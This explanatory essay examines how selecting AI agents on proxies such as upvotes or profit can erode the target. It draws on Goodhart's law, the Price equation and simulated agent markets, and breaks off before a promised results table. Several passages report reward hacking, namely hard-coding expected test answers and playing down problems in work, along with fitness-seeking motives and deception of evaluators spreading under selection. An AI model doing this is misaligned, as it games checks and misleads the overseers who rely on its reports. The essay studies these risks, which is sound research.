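# Selection signals and proxy failure in populations of interacting AI agents

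## What is a selection signal, and what does it stand in for?

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that acts to complete a task with little step-by-step direction. Agents increasingly answer questions, write code, trade and post alongside one another. When people or programs copy some agents and drop others, the agents form a population, and the selection signal is the measured quantity that determines which ones continue. It may be a vote count, a sales figure, a test score or a verified result, and it usually stands in for something harder to measure.

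Suppose a website runs a hundred agents that answer readers' questions, and readers upvote the answers they like. Every week the operator deletes the ten agents with the fewest upvotes and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the ten with the most. The operator's target is true and useful answers. Checking thousands of answers would take too long, so the operator uses the upvote count as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. The count is also the selection signal, because the operator uses it to decide which agents to copy and delete. If the operator only displayed the count on a dashboard and nobody acted on it, it would still be a proxy for quality, but it would not be a selection signal because it would not change the agents.

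Suppose a question-and-answer site copies agents each week according to the upvotes they receive. If readers upvote correct answers more often than wrong ones, the site ends up with more agents that answer correctly, which is what the operator wanted. But if readers also upvote answers because they sound sure, the site also ends up with more agents that sound sure whether or not they are right, which the operator did not want.

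### What passes from one agent to the next

Three conditions, which biologists worked out for living things, are enough to produce such changes. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) traces perhaps the most cited summary of them to *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970). Individuals differ (variation). Their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness or, for things that people copy, differential propagation). Parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that do so too (heredity). Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he included cultural inheritance as well as genetic. He also did not require a struggle over scarce resources. If two bacterial strains have more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still becomes a growing share of the population.

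The heredity condition is easy to overlook. If last week's ten best agents merely drew easy questions, their copies will do no better than average and the population will not move. Something that helped the parent has to reach the copy. AI agents have several parts that can carry it, and people or programs can copy each part separately, with changes. (Whether the result deserves the name of Darwinian evolution is a matter of dispute.)

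Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the most obvious carrier. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public repository, and drew family trees linking each adapted model to its parent. One IBM model had 146 descendants, in a tree five generations deep. Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did, but the comparison used the models' descriptive text, such as licence, language and task, and did not include their weights.

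A system prompt, the standing text instructions that a language model receives before its task, is much easier to copy. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a population in which only the system prompt passed between agents. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a language model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, and a new agent started with the rewritten version. Agents can also pass on code. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents, picks a parent from it, has that parent modify its own code, and evaluates the result before keeping or discarding it. The agents cannot change the rules for picking parents and maintaining the archive.

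Outside the laboratory, much of the copying concerns skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, that give an agent a new ability. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo et al., 2026) compared 137,470 public skills and found that two-thirds closely resembled at least one other. Within families of skills that share a name, 97% of pairs were modified variants and 3% were identical. The paper notes that resemblance does not prove copying, since two people can write much the same thing independently. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong et al., 2026) provides firmer evidence because it used the software site GitHub, where the record shows which copy came from which original. Starting from 67,264 public copies of six popular collections, it documented 1,126 cases of users altering a published skill. About nine in ten of the copies showed no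 work beyond the first five minutes, so most copying in this sample involved no visible change.

Stored memories and posts pass on traits less reliably, because an agent may read a text without adopting what is in it. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warns that a motive arising in one running copy of a model could spread to others through persistent memory or shared context. As a precedent, it cites the period when Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, often called itself "Mecha-Hitler", which it interprets as a chance trait that spread from text to text. The essay describes its wider warning as speculative.

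### Who or what selects

On the imaginary website, a person does the selecting. In practice, a procedure often does it, and the people who set up the procedure may not think of it as selection.

A training run is one such procedure. In reinforcement learning, a program scores each attempt at a task and adjusts the model's weights so that whatever led to high-scoring actions has more influence on later ones. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats this as selection among patterns of computation inside a model, with successive versions of the model taking the place of separate agents. A market selects when losses drive agents out and successful ones get copied. Users select when they install a neighbour's set-up. The main public registry of skills ranks them by install count, according to *@skills* (2026), so each user's choice affects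 what the next user sees first. A feed's ranking rule decides which posts other agents read, and so which ones they can imitate or store. A judge model, a language model that grades other models' work, selects whenever a program keeps the high-graded work and discards the rest.

These selectors use three kinds of signal. Engagement is the amount of attention something gets, counted in clicks, replies, votes or time. Approval is a favourable judgement by a person or a model that does not check it against the facts. A checked outcome is a result established by something other than opinion, such as whether a forecast came true, a program runs or a proof passes machine verification. A false answer can get as many replies as a true one, and can win approval if it is convincing, but it should fail a sound check.

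Real signals are often mixtures. A single upvote expresses approval, but a feed that ranks by number of votes measures engagement. The main example in the Alignment Forum post is a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases passed plus a score from a reward model, which is trained to predict which outputs people would prefer. This reward combines a checked outcome with an approval score, so an agent can raise the total by improving either. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes a shift in skill marketplaces from admitting a skill on one verifier's score to using aggregate signals of usefulness and moderation.

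Checked outcomes are also proxies. Passing the tests stands in for working code, but some tests are wrong. In the post's example, an agent that passes only the correct tests scores lower than one that also passes the wrong ones.

### Selection without an aim

Selection can work on the question site without any agent wanting upvotes. An agent may not know how many votes it has received or that agents are copied. If its prompt happens to make it sound confident, and readers like confidence, more agents will sound confident next month. Pilgrim and colleagues designed their market so that agents could not plan around the payment rule. Nobody told the agents the rule, and they had no feedback or memory.

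Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, made the same point about firms. He argued that realised profit determines which firms survive, whatever their owners intend and even if the owners do not know that profit is the criterion. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes although no traveller has changed course.

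Selection of this kind can make things worse without anyone misbehaving. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, modelled a population in which the methods of laboratories that publish a lot spread to others. The modelled scientists never cheat, but their methods deteriorate and false discoveries multiply because less rigorous work yields more publishable results for the same effort.

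A reward-seeking agent, by contrast, internally estimates what will earn reward and picks its actions accordingly. The Alignment Forum post uses the wider term "fitness-seeker" for agents that aim at reward, deployment or anything else closely tied to being selected. Selection can produce such agents because aiming at the signal is a good way to score well on it. By the post's reasoning, selection could equally produce a combination of narrower motives and habits that together earn just as much reward, even if none of them is a desire for reward.

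It is hard to tell from behaviour whether an agent is after reward or has a habit that past selection built. Redwood Research lists things that current AI systems do to score well, such as writing expected test answers directly into the code and playing down problems in their work. Such reward hacking (earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task) fits both kinds of agent. The difference should show when the signal changes. Redwood Research expects a fitness-seeker to adjust after very little new training, because it mainly has to learn what now earns reward. Agents without such an aim are more like Alchian's travellers and carry on as before until copying and deletion, or further training, replace the old habit. Agents that think may not fit either description for long. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the original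 post, acknowledges that the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation affect an AI's motives.

### Goodhart's law and proxy failure

The problem with selecting on a proxy is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. In its popular form, the law warns that a measure stops being a good one once it "becomes a target". Here "target" means the number that people are trying to raise, which is the proxy in the terms introduced above. In 1976 the social scientist Donald Campbell similarly wrote, in a passage that Smaldino and McElreath quote, that a social indicator attracts more corruption the more heavily people rely on it for decisions.

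Neither formulation explains why this should happen. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation that covers biology, economics and organisations. In each case, it describes a regulator that has a goal but rewards or selects "agents" according to a proxy. The goal corresponds to the target. An "agent" here is anything under regulation, not just an AI agent. It could be a schoolteacher, a peacock, or a video on a platform that promotes whatever gets clicks and viewing time.

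Their opening case is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid for dead rats. The corpses piled up, so the officials switched to paying one cent per tail. Tailless rats began to appear in the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. When the payments ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

Paying for the goal directly was hardly possible. John and colleagues give three reasons why regulators fall back on proxies. First, many goals are impossible to observe directly. Nobody could keep a running count of Hanoi's rats, for example. Second, regulators cannot foresee all the effects of their rule. Third, they have to choose among options consistently, which pushes them towards ranking everything on a single scale. The operator of the question site faces all three limits.

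On their account, pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents, through reward or selection, and there are also ways to raise it that do not serve the goal to the same degree. An agent on the question site can gain upvotes by being right, but also by flattering the reader, sounding certain or answering first. Selection favours the methods that gain the most votes for the least effort, and in practice methods that serve only the proxy often seem to take less effort.

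This account of proxy failure does not depend on intent, although the rat breeders acted deliberately. In addiction, a drug raises dopamine, which John and colleagues treat as one of the brain's proxies for value, and patterns of drug-seeking grow stronger without any intent to cheat. Passive variation is enough, because a population that keeps producing variants will eventually include one that raises the proxy easily.

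John and colleagues use "proxy failure" for any divergence between proxy and goal. In the stricter and more serious sense, the proxy rises under selection while progress toward the goal stalls or reverses. They do not claim this is inevitable, and they say the link they propose between a system's complexity and the risk of divergence has not yet been rigorously tested. Several things can keep a proxy useful. Some proxies depend so directly on the goal that they cannot be faked, as biologists assume of certain animal signals. Others inflate but remain informative, just as rising marks can still rank students correctly.

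The regulator may itself be under selection. The question site's operator has a strong reason to repair the signal if readers lose money on wrong answers and leave, but much less reason if its income depends only on traffic.

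## When does selecting on a proxy harm the target?

Copying agents according to their upvotes can raise or lower their average truthfulness, depending on which agents are copied most. Evolutionary biologists have an exact method for calculating this kind of change.

### The Price equation

George Price published his equation for natural selection in 1970. Its derivation starts with two numbers for each agent in a population. The first, z, is the trait of interest, here the share of the agent's answers that are true. The second, w, is the number of copies the agent leaves in the next round, counting an agent that survives as one copy of itself. Copies may differ from the original, so the derivation also uses Δz, the average z of an agent's copies minus the agent's own z.

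An agent that leaves four copies counts four times in the next round's average. The new mean is therefore the average of w × (z + Δz) over the original agents, divided by the mean of w. Subtract the old mean of z, and the part without Δz becomes (average of w × z − mean w × mean z) / mean w. The expression in brackets is the covariance of w and z, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Writing E for an average over the original agents gives

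change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(w × Δz) / mean w

The covariance term is the effect of selection. The other term is the effect of transmission, which is any change in the trait between an agent and its copies.

Suppose four agents on the question site have truthfulness 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Readers like bold answers, and the agents leave 1, 1, 2 and 4 exact copies. Mean truthfulness falls from 0.65 to (0.9 + 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4) / 8 = 0.5375 among the eight agents of the next round, a change of −0.1125. No individual agent became less truthful; the mean fell because the less truthful agents left more copies. The equation gives the same change. The average of w × z is 1.075 and the product of the means is 2 × 0.65 = 1.3, so the covariance is −0.225, and dividing by the mean of w, which is 2, gives −0.1125.

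Meanwhile, if the copies are as popular as their parents, the signal improves: the average number of copies per agent rises from 2 to 2.75 while truthfulness falls. Replacing z with w in the selection term gives the variance of w divided by its mean, which cannot be negative. This is a version of the biologist Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem", which *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives from the Price equation. With exact copying, selection cannot lower average reproductive success, but it can move any other trait in either direction.

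The Price equation records change in a population but does not predict it. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes its standard forms as simply notation for change. They hold for any population, so no experiment could refute them. Predicting the next round requires knowing what the covariance and the copying errors will be in that round.

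Copying errors deserve more attention with AI agents than with most organisms, because a person or a model may rewrite each copy on purpose. If the operator's edits raise the truthfulness of every new prompt by 0.05, the fall in the example shrinks from 0.1125 to 0.0625. Rewriting can also undo what selection achieves. If a prompt is copied four times a round but three of the copies break when a model rewrites them, the prompt only replaces itself, while the lineage of a prompt copied twice doubles each round if both copies work. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris cites experiments with viruses that support the idea.

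Harris argues that when AIs design their successors, the process is very different from evolution by small random mutations, since an AI may have little in common with its immediate parent. In Harris's model, even reproductive success need not increase. It converges on the highest reachable value if reproductive success has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. The model leaves out communication between AIs, and its AIs cannot adapt their designs to what others do.

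### Traits that travel together

Price's covariance does not reveal why the truthful agents left so few copies. Readers may dislike the truth, or they may like boldness, which in this population happens to go with error. In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published an equation that separates the two possibilities:

response = covariance matrix × selection gradient

The response is the change in the mean of each trait. The selection gradient has one entry, β, for each trait: the rise in relative copy number when that trait goes up by one unit and the others stay put. The covariance matrix records how much each trait varies and how the traits vary together. For answer quality and display (a confident tone, neat formatting and the like), the first line of the equation reads

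change in quality = Var(quality) × β(quality) + Cov(quality, display) × β(display)

Suppose display and quality each have a variance of 1, and readers reward display with a gradient of 0.5 but give no credit for quality. If the covariance between the traits is +0.6, quality rises by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If it is −0.4, quality falls by 0.2. Display rises by 0.5 in both cases. Since readers behave the same way in both, the opposite effects on quality come entirely from how the traits covary among the available agents.

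In the first case, an operator would see the better agents leaving more copies and could easily conclude that readers recognise quality. In the second case, quality would keep falling unless readers rewarded it directly, with a gradient above 0.2. Harris considers a situation in which human evaluation rewards both traits in AIs at once. If deceiving the evaluators increases an AI's reproductive success beyond what its real capability would produce, selection raises capability and deception together.

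Frank derives the matrix equation from the selection term of the Price equation by regressing copy number on the traits. Frank also shows that several common methods of training a single model have the same form, with the slope of performance in place of the selection gradient and a measure of curvature in place of the covariance matrix. The problem of linked traits can therefore arise when training a single model as well as in populations that copy agents.

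The covariance matrix can change from round to round. Selection on display reduces the variation in display, and with it the covariance between display and quality. If the variance in display halves and quality is linearly related to display, a covariance of +0.6 falls to +0.3, so the same preference among readers yields half the gain in quality.

Selection can also create a negative correlation between the proxy and the target where there was none. For example, a population might have equal numbers of four types of agent: good and polished, good and plain, poor and polished, and poor and plain. Quality and polish are then uncorrelated. Readers value both, so the poor and plain agents get the fewest votes and the operator deletes them. Every remaining plain agent is good, but only half of the polished ones are, so the correlation between quality and polish is now −0.5. If readers then start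 voting on polish alone, selecting on their votes will lower average quality.

New variants can also change the covariance between proxy and target. If an altered prompt produces polish without the work that used to accompany it, and its copies spread, a positive covariance can turn negative. A correlation measured before selection starts is therefore weak evidence about later rounds. The algebra doesn't determine the sign of the covariance, so it has to be found through experiments such as Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market.

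### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can occur together.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Votes are partly luck, so the agents with the most votes tend to be both good and lucky. If quality and luck are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an agent that scores two points above average is on average only one point above it in quality. The winners are worse than their votes suggest, but still better than the rest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It rates regressional failure as the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian statistics can be used to discount a high score for probable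 luck. Manheim and Garrabrant say it is unavoidable with any inexact measure. Both are right, because discounting corrects the operator's expectations, but some lucky agents will still get copied ahead of better ones.

In extremal failure, selection pushes the population into a region where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. Suppose that among ordinary agents, those that cite more sources are more accurate. After many rounds of selection for citations, the agents cite forty sources per answer, and most of the links are padding. The relationship may never have been a straight line and only looked like one over a short range, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Or it may actually change beyond some point, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limits.

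Judge models and reward models are vulnerable to this kind of failure because they learn from examples. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), their scores track quality early in training. Strong optimisation then leads to outputs of a kind that was rare in the examples, and superficial features dominate the scores of these outputs.

Causal failure occurs when someone acts on a correlation as if it were a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical case in which longer answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long. An operator who notices this pattern and adds "write at length" to every system prompt will get longer answers that are no more informative. Selecting the existing agents that write the longest answers would have worked better, at least at first, because those agents write more when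 they have more to say. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore use "causal" only for interventions, and classify mistakes about causes in pure selection as regressional or extremal. The 2022 paper uses the term more loosely, for selection by a reward model that has learned to favour length.

Adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims. Hanoi's rat farmers were responding to a payment, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a subtler version that needs no payment. Suppose an agent's developer wants to promote a product and knows that the site copies whatever gets votes, and that flattery gets votes. The developer has the agent mention the product only in its most flattering answers. Over all its answers, the agent promotes the product no more than before, but the operator's selection now spreads the answers that contain the advertisement.

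*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not measure adversarial failure, because models at the time were too weak for adversarial strategies, and it warned that its results might not hold for stronger models. Today's agents do exploit flaws in grading, so the results may not apply to them.

### Failures that need several parties

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) adds five failures that arise when several parties optimise at once, each with incomplete knowledge of the others.

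Accidental steering can happen without any agent intending harm. Each agent can push a shared system only a little, and each push is helpful on its own, but the combined pushes do harm once they pass a threshold. For example, one agent that ends its answers with a follow-up question may keep a discussion going, but when fifty agents do this, the answers are hard to find among the questions. Manheim cites two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other's prices until an ordinary biology book was priced at tens of millions of dollars.

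Coordination failure is a clash between agents whose goals are compatible. If agents bid against one another for computing time, the resources they spend on bidding are no longer available for using that time. Similarly, scientists who all want good research have less time to do it when they compete for grants.

The other three failures involve an opponent and a victim:

- **Adversarial optimisation.** The opponent knows what the victim optimises and steers it towards cases that it handles badly. A trader may buy shares to set off other traders' trend-following programs, and then profit from the price change.
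- **Input spoofing and filtering.** The opponent plants false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides true evidence, such as trades made in private venues.
- **Goal co-option.** The opponent controls the computer system on which the victim runs or relies, and changes its reward function, its outputs or the labels on its training data.

Manheim's models are deliberately simple, and the examples come mostly from finance and online commerce before language-model agents existed. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) applies similar reasoning to current systems. When many agents share one reward function, they all optimise for the same flaw at once, and when agents vote on results, they can learn from each other's successful gaming. The paper describes these threats but does not measure how often they occur.

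One remedy Manheim discusses is to select less strongly, by picking at random from the top-scoring share of options instead of always taking the best. This helps against accidental over-selection but does not defend against an opponent. How large the share should be depends on the pattern of errors in the proxy.

### How hard can an operator select?

We can model the proxy as the target plus an error, where the error is everything in an agent's score that does not come from quality. The operator keeps the agents that score above a threshold, then raises the threshold. The effect on average quality depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. With a normal distribution, they become rare extremely fast. The tail of a heavy-tailed distribution shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so enormous errors remain a real possibility. In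 a power law, for example, doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a fixed factor. Vote counts may well have heavy-tailed errors if an occasional post goes viral for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Suppose half of the agents are good, with quality 1, and half are poor, with quality 0. To pass a bar of 4, a good agent needs an error above 3 and a poor agent needs one above 4. The table shows how many times more likely a good agent is to pass under three error distributions: a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and a power law in which the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1.

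| Bar | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 4 | 43 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | about 14,800 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

With normal errors, a higher bar separates good agents from poor ones more sharply. With exponential errors, raising the bar doesn't change the separation. With power-law errors, nearly every agent that passes a high bar has a very large error in its favor, and one extra point of quality hardly changes an agent's chance of passing. In that case, the share of good agents among those that pass rises from 50% with no bar to 89% at a bar of 2, then falls to 70% at 4 and 58% at 10, and approaches 50% as the bar rises further.

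El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove general results for proxies whose error is independent of the target. When the target has an upper limit and the error is exponentially distributed, further selection eventually stops helping but does no harm, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. When the error follows a power law, they find a strong Goodhart's law, in which further selection first raises the average target value and then lowers it, and the correlation between proxy and target among the top scorers turns negative.

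*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers targets with no upper limit. If the proxy's error is independent of the target and its tail is lighter than any exponential, the target's average among selected agents grows without bound as the selection threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, that average returns to the average of the unselected population, so extreme selection does no better or worse on average than picking agents at random.

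Whether selecting on a proxy harms the target depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to that of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and quality among top scorers approaches 1. An extreme score is more likely to reflect high quality in a field where a few agents are vastly better than the rest.

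All these results assume that the size of the error doesn't depend on quality, which is easily violated. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which agents of middling quality have widely scattered errors and all other agents have none. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, the highest scores go almost entirely to middling agents with lucky errors, so raising the bar eventually stops improving quality. For example, middling agents might post provocative answers that readers either love or hate.

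Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study cases where the error depends on the target. If the two are jointly normal and the target varies more than the error, selection keeps raising the target even when they are correlated. The target rises with the proxy at a rate equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the proxy, so the covariance that sets the direction of the first round also sets it at every higher threshold. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors are more likely for options with lower target values. Selection then drives the target down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which the target falls without limit because the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors.

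Evidence from real reward models also suggests that their errors depend on true quality. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two open reward models and found score distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. That suggests the errors are light-tailed too, which would be harmless if they were independent of quality. Yet the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had shown that true quality declined under strong optimisation against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, and that the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They allow that better searches might still find heavy tails.

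Selecting on a proxy can give a poor result on the target even when the two are highly correlated overall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The proxy underestimated this drift, but its correlation with the target was still 0.8. The version that scored highest on the proxy scored 986 on the target, while the highest target score of any version was 56,539.

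Weaker selection on the same proxy may still do good. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a result it calls Goldilocks' Law: a proxy can improve on the present state of affairs however little information it contains about the true objective, provided the agent's capabilities are limited enough. In the same model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information.

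El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for how selective to be when a proxy's errors follow a power law and the target has an upper limit. If proxy and target have a correlation of 0.9 across the whole population, keeping fewer than about the top half can already be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same formula, a site that copies the best ten of its hundred agents would need about 0.995. The rule is too strict when the target is also heavy-tailed. In one such case that they computed, selection became harmful only when it kept about one option in four million.

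## What happens to the traits that a market does not pay for?

In a market, profit is the selection signal, but prices rarely cover everything a customer cares about, so some of an agent's traits don't affect its profit. The Lande-Arnold equation implies that these traits will still change if they correlate with a trait that does. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately produced this effect in two small markets that paid for different things.

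### Two markets for arithmetic

Each run began with 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new five-digit numbers each round. The researchers switched off the model's separate thinking mode, so an agent could work through the steps only by writing them in its answer.

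Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, they paid a fine of 500 for each error and nothing for length. In the token market, errors cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and was replaced by a copy of a profitable survivor with a rewritten prompt. The model that rewrote the prompts was instructed to vary them and had no information about the market.

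In the accuracy market, an agent that answers correctly with probability a earns an average of 100 − 500 × (1 − a) per round, so it needs 80% accuracy to break even. The first agents were right 37% of the time, and at that rate an agent loses an average of 215 per round. In the token market, an agent that writes t tokens earns 100 − t per round whether or not its answer is correct, so it must use no more than 100 tokens to break even. The first agents averaged 309 tokens, and an agent that keeps this up loses 209 per round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round.

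A third set of runs, the neutral condition, had no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, two agents chosen at random dropped out, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents replaced them. The table gives averages over ten runs of each kind.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
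| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of final agents | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy in the token market collapsed although no payment depended on it. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use were correlated at 0.82. The correlation was almost as high in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so selection did not create it. It comes from the model, which gets long multiplications right more often when it writes out the steps. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew of this link, so the collapse demonstrates the mechanism more than it reveals something new about arithmetic. An operator may not know in advance which other traits are linked.

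The agents did not know the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, yet the surviving prompts read as if someone had written them for their market. Late prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator", "Do not write a single word" and "Silence is mandatory". Those in the accuracy market included "Work through each problem step by step" and "Double-check your calculations". In the token market, a rewrite that happened to forbid written working saved the agent money, so that agent lasted longer and was more likely to become a parent.

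Selection also lasted longer in the token market. At 94% accuracy, an agent in the accuracy market makes 70 a round and has little risk of bankruptcy. At 160 tokens, an agent in the token market still loses 60 a round, so even the late populations kept losing agents. About two agents a round went bankrupt in the token market, compared with 0.74 in the accuracy market. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. If an operator then began to fine agents for errors, selection could act on little besides variants of one silent calculator, at least until rewriting produced something new.

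### What rewriting does without selection

Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the accuracy market, but it also rose from 38% to 67% in the neutral condition, where agents lived and died at random. Selection may therefore not explain the whole rise in the accuracy market. In the Price equation, the neutral rise may belong to the transmission term, because a language model asked to vary a prompt may tend to add instructions, including instructions to show working. The neutral rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests). With only ten runs, however, that is weak evidence that rewriting has no effect, and Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule one out.

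*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) gives a more general reason to expect such drift. It studied chains in which each model rewrites the previous model's output. A bias too small to detect in one rewrite could build up along the chain until further rewriting hardly changed the text.

The accuracy market's result was 27 percentage points higher than the neutral condition's 67%, and the token market's was 57 points lower. Both differences are statistically significant. The token market's lower token use is also significant, but the accuracy market's higher token use is not. The 27 points may be an underestimate, because the neutral condition replaced nearly three times as many agents per round as the accuracy market did, which gave any bias in the rewriting more chances to affect the result.

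The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and a pilot helped the researchers set the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction. Agents did not communicate or trade, so this was a market only in the sense that survival depended on money. One payment rule fined errors but did not charge for length, and the other charged for length but did not fine errors, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of either price.

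Many real customers would charge for both errors and tokens, but no run did. The final averages give a rough idea of how large the fine per error would have to be for accurate agents to earn more. Agents from the accuracy market wrote 283 more tokens per answer than agents from the token market and made 84 fewer errors per hundred answers. If each token costs 1 unit, the two types earn the same when the fine is about 337 units (283 / 0.84). With a smaller fine, the agents from the token market earn more. They would therefore still earn more from a customer who fined errors 500 units but checked only half the answers, because the average fine would be 250 units per error.

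A similar market can improve its agents when the money comes from solving the task. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave a stream of mathematics problems to planning, executing and verifying agents, which differed only in their prompts and could write only short outputs. At each step the agents bid for the right to act, and the winner paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it, so an agent could earn money by leaving a problem in a state from which others would pay to continue. Amended versions replaced bankrupt agents, and rich agents produced variants.

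With a small Llama model, accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run and 43.9% on average. A single agent using the same model without these restrictions scored 51.9%. Agents paid nothing for output up to a length cap, so they gained nothing by shortening working that already fitted under it.

### Private payoff and group welfare

A customer can at least fine an agent for a wrong answer, but often nobody charges it for harm to other people. Suppose many AI assistants share an online service that slows down under heavy use. Each assistant does better for its own user by sending more requests, but if they all do this, everyone waits. If people copy the assistants that served their users best, the selection signal is private payoff, which is a poor proxy for the welfare of the group.

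*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated a population of 512 users in this position. Each user had a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude, Collective or Selfish. For every game and attitude, each model had written 512 strategies in plain language and translated them into code. The Collective prompts described the strategy they requested with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and the Selfish prompts used words such as "self-interested" or "opportunistic". The programs could react to events within a game but did not otherwise learn.

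The users' assistants played three games of 20 rounds each. In every round, each player either cooperated or defected, knowing only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

In the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players. In a group of four, each player ends up with 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. If three contribute, they end up with 1.5 each and the fourth player has 2.5. A contributor gets back half of its own unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 of it in a group of 64.

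In the collective-risk game, every player receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and those who do not contribute keep an extra 1. The group earns most when exactly half contribute.

In the common-pool game, players harvest a shared stock, and a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator. If everyone cooperates, half the stock remains, and the stock then grows back to its full size. If everyone defects in the first round, nothing remains to grow back, so all later harvests are zero.

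In all three games, a defector earns more in a given round than a cooperator in the same group, as long as there is any stock to harvest. In each generation the users played at least four games in random groups. Each user then looked at one other user, chosen at random, and adopted that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^−d)

where d is the other user's payoff minus their own, on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal payoffs the probability is 50%. It reaches 73% when the other user did as much better as possible, and falls to 27% when they did as much worse as possible. That is a mild preference for success, but it acted over 2,000 generations. Occasional random changes of model or attitude kept every option available.

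The next table shows the average outcome over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled so that 0% is the lowest total the game allows and 100% is the highest.

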